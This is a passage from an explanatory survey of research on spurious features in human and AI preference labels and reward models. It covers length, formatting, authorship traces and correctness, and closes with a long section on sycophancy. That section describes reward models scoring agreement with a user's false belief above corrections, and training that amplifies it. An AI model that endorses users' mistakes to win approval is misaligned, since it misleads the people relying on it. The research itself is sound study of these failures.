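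This method can miss any feature the language model doesn't propose. When Movva and colleagues ran it on LMArena, a collection of votes by visitors to a public chatbot comparison site, its top rules didn't include the voters' preference for Markdown formatting or for unsafe answers. Its rules tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity.

### Finding features in embeddings

Movva and colleagues' own method, WIMHF (the initials of their paper's title), looks for patterns in the responses before using a language model or the labels. It has four steps.

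An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. WIMHF computes an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each of the two responses and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result reflects how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

**Training a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. Here it approximates each difference as

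e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂,

where e(A) and e(B) are the two embeddings, the d's are 32 directions shared by the whole dataset, and the z's state how much of each direction a particular pair needs. Only about four of the z's are nonzero for a typical pair. This restriction pushes the network towards directions that each capture one recognizable difference, such as lists instead of paragraphs. The sign of z shows which response has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

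To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs with large values of z and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different samples. A second model then tests each description on 300 other pairs by judging which response the description fits better. WIMHF keeps the description whose judgements correlate best with z, and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain. The mean correlation across all features is only 0.33, so the names describe the features only roughly.

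**Relating the features to the labels.** Only now do the labels come in. For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β is the effect of the feature at a given length. To make β easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate: how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than when the other response does.

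They applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data behind Tülu 3. These are some of the larger effects:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
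| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10% | 18% |

A change of −31% means that when one response in LMArena refuses and the other doesn't, the refusal wins about 35% of the time. Movva and colleagues confirmed that large values of this feature mostly came from pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. HH-RLHF's annotators leaned the other way, choosing responses that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets, as is common practice, may therefore be training on contradictory signals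 about the same behavior. (Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs made reward models trained on them much safer.)

An effect can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48%, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

To see how well these features explain the labels, Movva and colleagues compared their AUC with that of a fine-tuned reward model. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random pair whose first response won higher than a random pair whose first response lost, and chance is 0.5. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of features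 therefore captures most of what a reward model can predict about LMArena's labels, but much less of what it can predict about HH-RLHF's.

In the part of Community Alignment where annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. A language model judged the matches, and the high rate for random features suggests it accepted loose ones. But the gap is large, and WIMHF found the features without using the explanations.

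It's less clear how stable the features are. Movva and colleagues got similar features on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with different random seeds. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found the published features hard to reproduce on PRISM and Community Alignment. Many of their features were nearly identical to each other, whichever embedding model they used. They got more distinct features by also training the autoencoder to predict how reward models handled each pair, and the published Community Alignment features for sustainability and for prose instead of lists then reappeared. The strongest patterns probably don't depend on the details of the method, but there is less reason to trust the other features on any one list.

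### The blind spot for correctness

Before running WIMHF, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. They reasoned that correctness might largely determine the labels and that embeddings probably wouldn't capture it. This choice makes sense for a study of subjective preferences, but it removes the pairs that would best show whether correctness outweighs style.

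Putting the questions back wouldn't solve the problem. "Boil it for ten minutes" and "Boil it for four minutes" probably have almost the same embedding, because they share a topic, a tone and all but one word. When WIMHF subtracts one embedding from the other, little remains for the autoencoder. A compliment or a switch from paragraphs to bullet points is likely to leave a much larger difference. Since the autoencoder isn't trained on the labels, nothing in its training favors using one of its 32 features for a small difference, even if that difference decides many comparisons.

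*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies the same 32-feature design to the preferences of AI judges. It also tries a supervised version, which trains a network to predict the judge's choice and then extracts features from the network's internal representation. This should bring out small differences that help predict the choice. But the network's inputs are still embeddings, so it can't recover information about correctness that the embeddings don't contain.

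The conversations that remain in Movva and colleagues' data are mostly subjective, but they still contain dates, prices and advice that can be wrong. The regressions control for length but not for such errors. If formatted responses also tend to be more accurate, some of formatting's 19% advantage in LMArena is due to accuracy. WIMHF can show that LMArena voters penalized refusals more than they rewarded formatting because it measures both, but it doesn't measure correctness, so it can't compare the effect of correctness with either.

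### Which model wrote the response

Some spurious features come from how a dataset was assembled, so lists of suspected stylistic features rarely include them. Verhoeven and colleagues found two such features by studying which pairs a reward model has to memorize.

They trained the same reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 runs and absent from the other five. For each pair they then calculated

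counterfactual memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair not in training),

where each term is the average probability that the models gave to the chosen response winning. If both terms are high, the models can predict the pair from what they learned on other pairs. If only the first is high, they get the pair right because they trained on it. Memorized pairs are therefore exceptions to the general rules that a reward model has picked up, and they can reveal what those rules are.

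Verhoeven and colleagues described every response with 84 features, covering length, complexity, emotion, politeness, compliance and sycophancy, and added the information that came with the datasets. They trained a small network to predict each pair's results from these features and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions.

In PRISM, where responses to a user's first message came from 21 models, the strongest determinant was which model had written each response. Its average contribution was 0.47 for pairs in the training data and 0.44 for pairs outside it. The figures for length and complexity were 0.15 and 0.36, and those for sycophancy were 0.02 and 0.04. The reward models' input didn't include the name of the model that wrote each response, so they must have relied on traces of authorship in the text. Their ranking of the 21 models closely followed the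 users' own. When a user had rejected a response from a generally well-liked model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't.

The reward models could predict that a long, compliant response would win in pairs they had not seen, but they mostly had to memorize the pairs in which a short response or a refusal won.

In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the responses, so the reward models couldn't use authorship to predict which one was chosen. Instead, they had memorized something about the users. Pairs from participants with at most a secondary education were much harder to predict unless they were in the training data. These participants differed from the others in that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or choice of topics.

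These results have limits. To study memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one. They also held out each pair only five times, which makes the estimates noisy. A smaller replication with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but it provides little evidence about much larger models.

Authorship may also seem important because some of the 21 models were more accurate than others. None of the 84 features measures factual correctness, so any effect of accuracy would appear as an effect of authorship. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, which can't separate a model's style from its competence.

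### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

The finding matters most for datasets in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one. Authorship then predicts the label perfectly, so a reward model that could recognize the two authors would fit every pair without learning anything about quality. In PRISM, authorship is an imperfect predictor because every model sometimes loses to a less popular one.

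A regression on such data can't separate the strong model's accuracy from its verbal habits. The coefficients describe how the two models' writing differs, whether in accuracy, sentence length or use of semicolons. The recipe marks the weak model's answer as rejected even when it is better, so the data contain no pairs in which the weak model's answer is chosen.

Developers still have reasons to want a large gap in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that good chosen responses aren't enough if the rejected responses are also too strong, because this weakens the training signal. Its methods look for the best and worst responses from a pool of models, using a score for each response, whereas the fixed recipe assumes that the larger model did better. The paper also notes that small models often fail but occasionally produce a high-scoring response. This is useful here because it can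 produce pairs in which the weak model's answer is the chosen one.

Selecting for the widest gap will probably still put the strongest models on the chosen side most of the time. This is easy to check by counting how often each model's responses are chosen and rejected, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does. If the name of the model that wrote each response is enough to predict most of the labels, a reward model may be able to predict them from writing style.

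### What a correlation leaves open

A feature can predict the label even if no annotator cared about it. Strong–weak pairs are the extreme case, since they have no annotators. The sustainability result from Community Alignment is a subtler one. Responses that emphasized sustainability did much worse, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. The annotators seem to have rejected these responses because they were irrelevant. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left.

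A reward model trained on these pairs could learn either lesson. If it learns that mentions of sustainability are bad, it will also penalize them when a user asks how to reduce a factory's emissions. The correlation is therefore worth knowing about even though it misrepresents the annotators. Some of Findeis and colleagues' constitutions included rules favoring verbose or redundant responses. They doubt that annotators consciously followed such rules, but they too consider the correlation a reason to investigate and perhaps clean the data. They also warn that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well.

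Having people judge counterfactual pairs can show whether annotators care about a feature, and scoring such pairs with a reward model can show whether the model relies on it. The two results can differ, as they did for jargon.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines automatic discovery with this kind of test. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data must also predict them in another. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is preserved. If removing the pattern makes the trained classifier less confident in the associated label, the classifier was relying on that pattern.

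One study tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when one pattern was present, yet neither model measurably relied on it, though this is weak evidence because it rests on only 27 rewritten examples. The difference between the two models is more informative because it shows that a dataset's correlations don't determine which shortcuts a model will take.

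Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of comparisons for testing reward models. In one part, length and formatting were associated with rejected responses, and in the part on factual accuracy, Markdown headers predicted the label. They present these findings as known reward-model biases, but they didn't test a reward model, so the patterns are properties of the benchmark. Some of the patterns may not be spurious, since apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly in the safety part, and refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request.

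Rewriting can test only features that someone has already named, and it can't hold everything else fixed. Deleting "Great question!" from the egg answer changes little besides the flattery, but shortening the answer also removes content, perhaps the tip about cold water. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this problem. They also often removed several patterns in the same edit, so the measured effect may overstate the contribution of any single pattern.

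Rewriting lets an experimenter compare correctness with style directly. They can change "ten to twelve minutes" to "four minutes" in the egg answer and record how much the reward model's score changes, then restore the correct time, remove the bold type, and record the change again. Both effects are measured in the reward model's points, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether an embedding can represent the error.

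## Do length and formatting outweigh content?

Length and formatting outweigh content in some reward models. Several models from 2023 and 2024 often scored a long or neatly formatted wrong answer above a short correct one, though their training labels favored length and formatting only mildly. Some newer models do the opposite and reject correct answers when they are long.

### How much of the reward gain was length

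Language models usually write longer answers after reinforcement learning from preferences, and early papers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. Stack took its labels from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In the synthetic dataset RLCD, a model wrote both responses, under instructions that made the rejected one less helpful.

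They grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and compared the average rewards within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from length. The rest of the gain comes from a shift towards longer responses, which score higher.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length before → after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
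| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the longer response was the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because the responses from before and after training overlapped little in length. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the trained model's responses shorter, the share was 15%. Stack's share is probably high because its responses were already close to the length limit, so the model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

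WebGPT's labels favored length the least, but its reward model's scores tracked length the most closely, probably because the model had learned little else. It scored the chosen response higher only 61.5% of the time, barely better than always picking the longer response. Even a small weight on length can account for most of the variation in a score if the weights on other features are smaller still.

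The reward models' margins fit this explanation. On most training pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model scored the two responses about equally. Where the margin was large, the model tended to score the longer response higher, including on the great majority of the pairs it got wrong by a large margin.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

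reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, compared the results with responses from before training. On WebGPT, the model trained for length won 56% of comparisons and the model trained with the learned reward won 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

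By this measure, the learned reward models were no more useful than a word counter, but the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained for length wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight responses from the untrained model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty made the difference by discouraging the model from reaching the target length through repetition, so it had to write something more descriptive. Without the penalty, responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. A reward for length alone can therefore improve content too, which makes length hard to dismiss as purely spurious.

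### Which formats win

Formatting has received less study than length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined lists, bold type, emojis, links, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure" in *From Lists to Emojis*. In about 50,000 votes from LMArena, they found lists in 38.8% of winning responses and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap was much wider when GPT-4 was the judge. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, 42.8% of the responses it preferred used bold type, against 16.8% of those it rejected.

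Better models may format more, in which case these gaps are weak evidence about taste. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) encounters this problem in a French chatbot arena. Voters tended to give higher ratings to models that used more bold type, lists and headers on average, with a correlation of 0.60. After a statistical adjustment for style, the correlation was still 0.46. The adjustment may have removed a bias, or it may have taken away credit that some models had earned by organizing their answers clearly. The paper concludes that votes can't show which happened, and that finding out requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

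Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on automated judges. They collected responses that used a given format, removed the format, and asked each judge which version it preferred, with 200 pairs per format. The table shows how often the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
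| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

All five judges preferred bold type, but they differed on emojis and links. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

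A win rate near 100% shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If two responses are identical apart from bold type, a reward model that adds 0.01 points for bold type will score the bold version higher every time. In an ordinary comparison, a preference that small would change the result only when the two responses otherwise had almost the same score.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed a verdict. In each, GPT-4 preferred one response until the other had bold type, or bold type and a list. One prompt asked for the length of a building's shadow. Both responses were correct, but GPT-4 came to prefer the slightly less rigorous one once it was formatted. In the other example, formatting outweighed some depth. Neither example shows whether formatting can outweigh an error.

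### A preference learned from about a hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much data it takes to train a reward model to score a format higher. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled with GPT-4's scores, and removed every pair in which either response used the format. Then they added a few pairs whose responses differed only in the format, and always labeled the formatted version as the chosen one.

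Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% at 0.7%. The win rate for bold type rose less at first, from 57.5% to 61% at 0.14%, but reached 88% at 0.7%.

The 1,000-pair example helps to explain why so few pairs were enough. A feature's fitted weight depends on its reliability, not its frequency. Here the format was perfectly reliable, because the added pairs always favored it and the filtering had removed any pair that might have contradicted them. Without counterexamples, the weight keeps growing throughout training, and it grows faster with more pairs. If plain answers had sometimes beaten formatted ones in the dataset, the same hundred pairs would probably have had much less effect.

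Optimizing against the biased reward models then produced more formatting. With a reward model that had learned to prefer both bold type and lists, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised the share of selected responses with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting also increased, though usually by less, with the reward model trained without any formatted pairs.

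Training changed the language model much more than selection did. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that rarely used bold type and trained it in three ways, all using the reward model biased toward both formats. Offline DPO sampled responses to all the prompts once, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the updated model in each round. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also scored new responses throughout training.

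| | Before | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with bold type | 0.4% | 4.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| Responses with lists | 27.0% | 44.8% | 55.6% | 46.9% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 10.2% | 21.4% | 33.1% | 28.8% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 73.6% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 63.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 64.0% |

All three methods used the same number of reward model judgments, but the two that kept sampling new responses increased formatting more. Once the model writes more bold type, the reward model has more of it to select, so the effect builds with each round. Fresh samples may not fully explain the difference, because iterative DPO also measured drift from the latest model instead of the original one, which allowed it to move further.

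Iterative DPO more than tripled the win rate, while math and coding scores moved by less than four points. The win rate comes from an AI judge and is adjusted for length but not formatting, so some of the gain may come from the judge favoring bold type. The math and coding tests can't show how much, because ordinary answers may have improved in ways those tests don't measure.

### A mild regularity, magnified

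Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each rewritten counterfactual pair. The five features they tested were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon (discussed earlier), vagueness and flattery.

Rewriting a response can change more than the intended feature, so comparing an original with its rewrite would not isolate that feature's effect. GPT-4o therefore rewrote each response twice, first to strengthen the feature and then, starting from that rewrite, to weaken it. The test compares the two rewrites because both reflect GPT-4o's writing style.

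The paper defines two measures:

- skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature
- miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

An ideal model has zero miscalibration. Its skew should match people's skew, which needn't be 50%, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature. But matching the skew isn't enough. If people and a model each preferred the longer version in a third of the pairs, but chose independently, they would disagree on about 44% of them.

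The four reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the most extreme preference of the five biases. People preferred it about equally often, so miscalibration was low, at about 13–15%. Two judges who each chose the list 89.5% of the time, without regard to the prompt, would disagree on 19% of pairs. The agreement between models and people therefore comes mostly from a shared preference for lists and is weak evidence that the models' preference depends on whether a list suits the question.

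The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. GPT-4o was told to make the response longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding, which would explain why people disliked them. Naturally longer responses often contain more information, and people might well judge them differently.

The human verdicts on length are also noisy. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 80.7% on structure, though they could also call a tie, which lowers the score a little. Some of the models' miscalibration on length must therefore come from the raters. But random voting pulls skew towards 50%, so it can't explain why people preferred the shorter version in two thirds of the pairs.

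The models' preference for lists plausibly comes from the annotators, who favored structured responses 65.5% of the time in the Skywork sample. The models favor lists 89.5% of the time, but this increase doesn't necessarily mean that training inflated the preference. In the toy model, a 65.5% win rate gives a fitted weight of 0.64. When two responses differ only in whether they use a list, a model with that weight picks the list every time, because it always picks the higher-scoring response. Best-of-N also picks the highest-scoring response, so it too turns a mild tendency in the labels into a nearly uniform choice.

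For length and jargon, the models often preferred versions that people didn't, so something more must have happened. This difference also explains the gap between the average correlations mentioned earlier, +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The human average combines a positive correlation for structure with negative ones for other features, so it doesn't describe any single feature well.

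These results mostly show models exaggerating a mild pattern in the labels, which is a different problem from a feature dominating the labels. In the Skywork labels, plain responses won about a third of the time against structured ones. If structure had dominated, plain responses would almost never have won, even when they were better. The rewritten pairs can't show whether a feature would outweigh correctness, because none of them set a feature against a correct answer.

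### Plain and correct against polished and wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with examples such as a sentence about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

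The full benchmark covers 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, math and code. Most of its correct and incorrect responses come from the same model, GPT-4o, so knowing which model wrote a response is little help in judging whether it is correct. Each response has a short version, a detailed plain version and a detailed version with Markdown. The hard comparisons pair a correct response with an incorrect one written in a more elaborate style.

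Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, one of the best at the time, picked the correct response in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, compared with 70.1% over all style combinations. Length and formatting therefore slightly outweighed correctness when they conflicted with it. This is a severe test, since the short responses in the chat portion average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350. The short versions are also GPT-4o summaries of the detailed ones, so a correct math answer may have lost some of the reasoning that would help a judge recognize it as correct.

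Two years later, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on the hard comparisons before trying to correct the models. Accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%. The paper also collected LMArena pairs in which the voter had preferred the response that was shorter and no more formatted than the other. The five models scored the voter's choice higher in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. The most recent model, a small one from Skywork's second generation, was the most accurate on the hard comparisons but scored the voter's choice higher in just 22.9% of these pairs.

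The LMArena result is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from pairs in which a voter went against the usual taste, and these include careless votes and unusual preferences as well as cases where the plainer response really was better. A model that had learned the average voter's taste perfectly would also do badly on them. RM-Bench doesn't have this problem, because the response that should win is the correct one.

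### Newer models that penalize length

By 2026, some reward models had moved in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) from the same language model, and had that model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They then measured how often each reward model scored the original correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it did the same for the expanded version.

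| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose because it chose the longer text. The four newer models were far better at identifying correct solutions, but all four did worse when the correct solution was verbose.

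Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that the newer models' developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size, architecture and much else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The verbose solutions had also been rewritten, while the incorrect ones had not, so the newer models may have been penalizing traces of the rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues' second rewrite guards against this problem.

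Although the newer models penalize length in some tests, their rewards rose with length across the responses in RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures pool different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, as best-of-N does, the newer models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 on general instructions and from −0.02 to +0.03 on GSM8K. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though they used different prompts and different models to write the responses.

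These tests can give very different results for the same model. The scores from AllenAI's model had almost no correlation with length (+0.03) among ordinary solutions to the same math problem, but expanding the correct solution to nearly three times its length lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points.

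## Does agreement with the user outweigh truth?

On most prompts that researchers have tested, reward models score a correction above an answer that endorses the user's mistake, but on a large minority they score the endorsement higher.

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, whether the user states it outright or implies it through a loaded question. They measure a model's sycophancy as the fraction of its responses to prompts conveying such beliefs that endorse them. The definition is meant to exclude mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user.

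Agreement is harder to classify than length or bold type. When the user is right, agreeing is usually truthful, and the labels should reward it. Agreement becomes a spurious feature when the user is wrong.

### What human labels reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The comparison covered 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these comparisons. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

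Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, other things being equal. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The regression may overstate how much annotators liked sycophancy. The question put to GPT-4 covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs, and annotators should prefer a response that offers a vegetarian a meatless recipe. GPT-4 also sometimes misjudges truth. If the user is right and GPT-4 doesn't notice that one response is more accurate, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to agreement, much as the regression in the earlier example attributed the effect of quality to formatting when quality was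 left out.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model find users' claims in three datasets, judge whether each claim was valid, and rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The chosen response was slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, where agreement is warranted, the gaps were larger, at 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points.

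They also flagged two kinds of error. A response agrees wrongly if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and it objects wrongly if it strongly challenges a valid claim. Their counts show how often exactly one response in a pair made the error, and how often that response was nevertheless the chosen one:

| Dataset | Pairs with one wrong agreement | Wrong agreement chosen | Pairs with one wrong objection | Wrong objection chosen |
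|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 19.7% | 55% | 8.5% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 15.2% | 58% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 13.1% | 50% | 2.8% | 39% |

In LMArena, voters punished wrong objections much more consistently than they rewarded wrong agreement. A reward model that could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would learn to penalize wrong objections strongly and reward wrong agreement slightly. But across both kinds of claim, the more agreeable response won roughly 61% of the time, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish them would learn to reward agreement everywhere. Labels that are mostly right could therefore still teach a good deal of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the labels to test it.

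The averages also hide large differences between datasets. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in LMArena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and responses, and it's unclear which of these matters most. The grading is also noisy. Three language models graded the LMArena and HH-RLHF pairs, and any two of them agreed on whether a response wrongly sided with the user in only 71% to 78% of cases. Random grading errors pull win rates towards 50%, so the real lean towards agreement may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

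### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Ordinary preference data rarely contains a well-argued falsehood next to a well-argued correction, so Sharma and colleagues built such pairs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model then wrote paragraphs defending each misconception, and a reward model picked the best of 4,096 attempts.

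The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic paragraph above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. Length or detail could explain much of that result, since the comparison was between a full paragraph and one short sentence. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic paragraph. The sycophantic paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 itself was most inclined to believe, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space.

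Crowd-workers also preferred the explained correction in most cases, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no access to fact-checking tools and weren't the users who held the belief, so their mistakes probably came more from being persuaded than from liking to be agreed with. The comparison also favored the sycophantic responses by design, because only those had been selected from thousands of attempts.

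Selecting responses with the Claude 2 reward model (best-of-N sampling) had mixed effects. With an ordinary model, it made two kinds of sycophancy less common: changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the second kind became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. This is hard to explain if a reward model simply either favors sycophancy or doesn't.

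### When optimization increases agreement

The theory that Shapira and colleagues developed offers a possible explanation, because in it the effect of a reward depends on the responses that the starting model already writes. For a given prompt, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has the ideal solution

π_t(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(t·r(x,y)) / Z,

where π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, and t is the optimization strength (the inverse of the drift-penalty strength that was earlier called β). Z is the average of e^(t·r) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The change in how often the model agrees is then exactly

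Cov(A, e^(t·r)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Training amplifies sycophancy on a prompt if this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses tend to be the ones with large reward weights.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) among them, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and each agreeing response scores 1 point while each correction scores 0. With t = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the model were already confident of the facts and agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to just 2.7%.

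When optimization is weak, e^(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, so whether agreement becomes more or less common depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections. This gap depends on how the starting model writes. A reward model like Claude 2's may score agreement above curt corrections but below corrections that explain the user's mistake.

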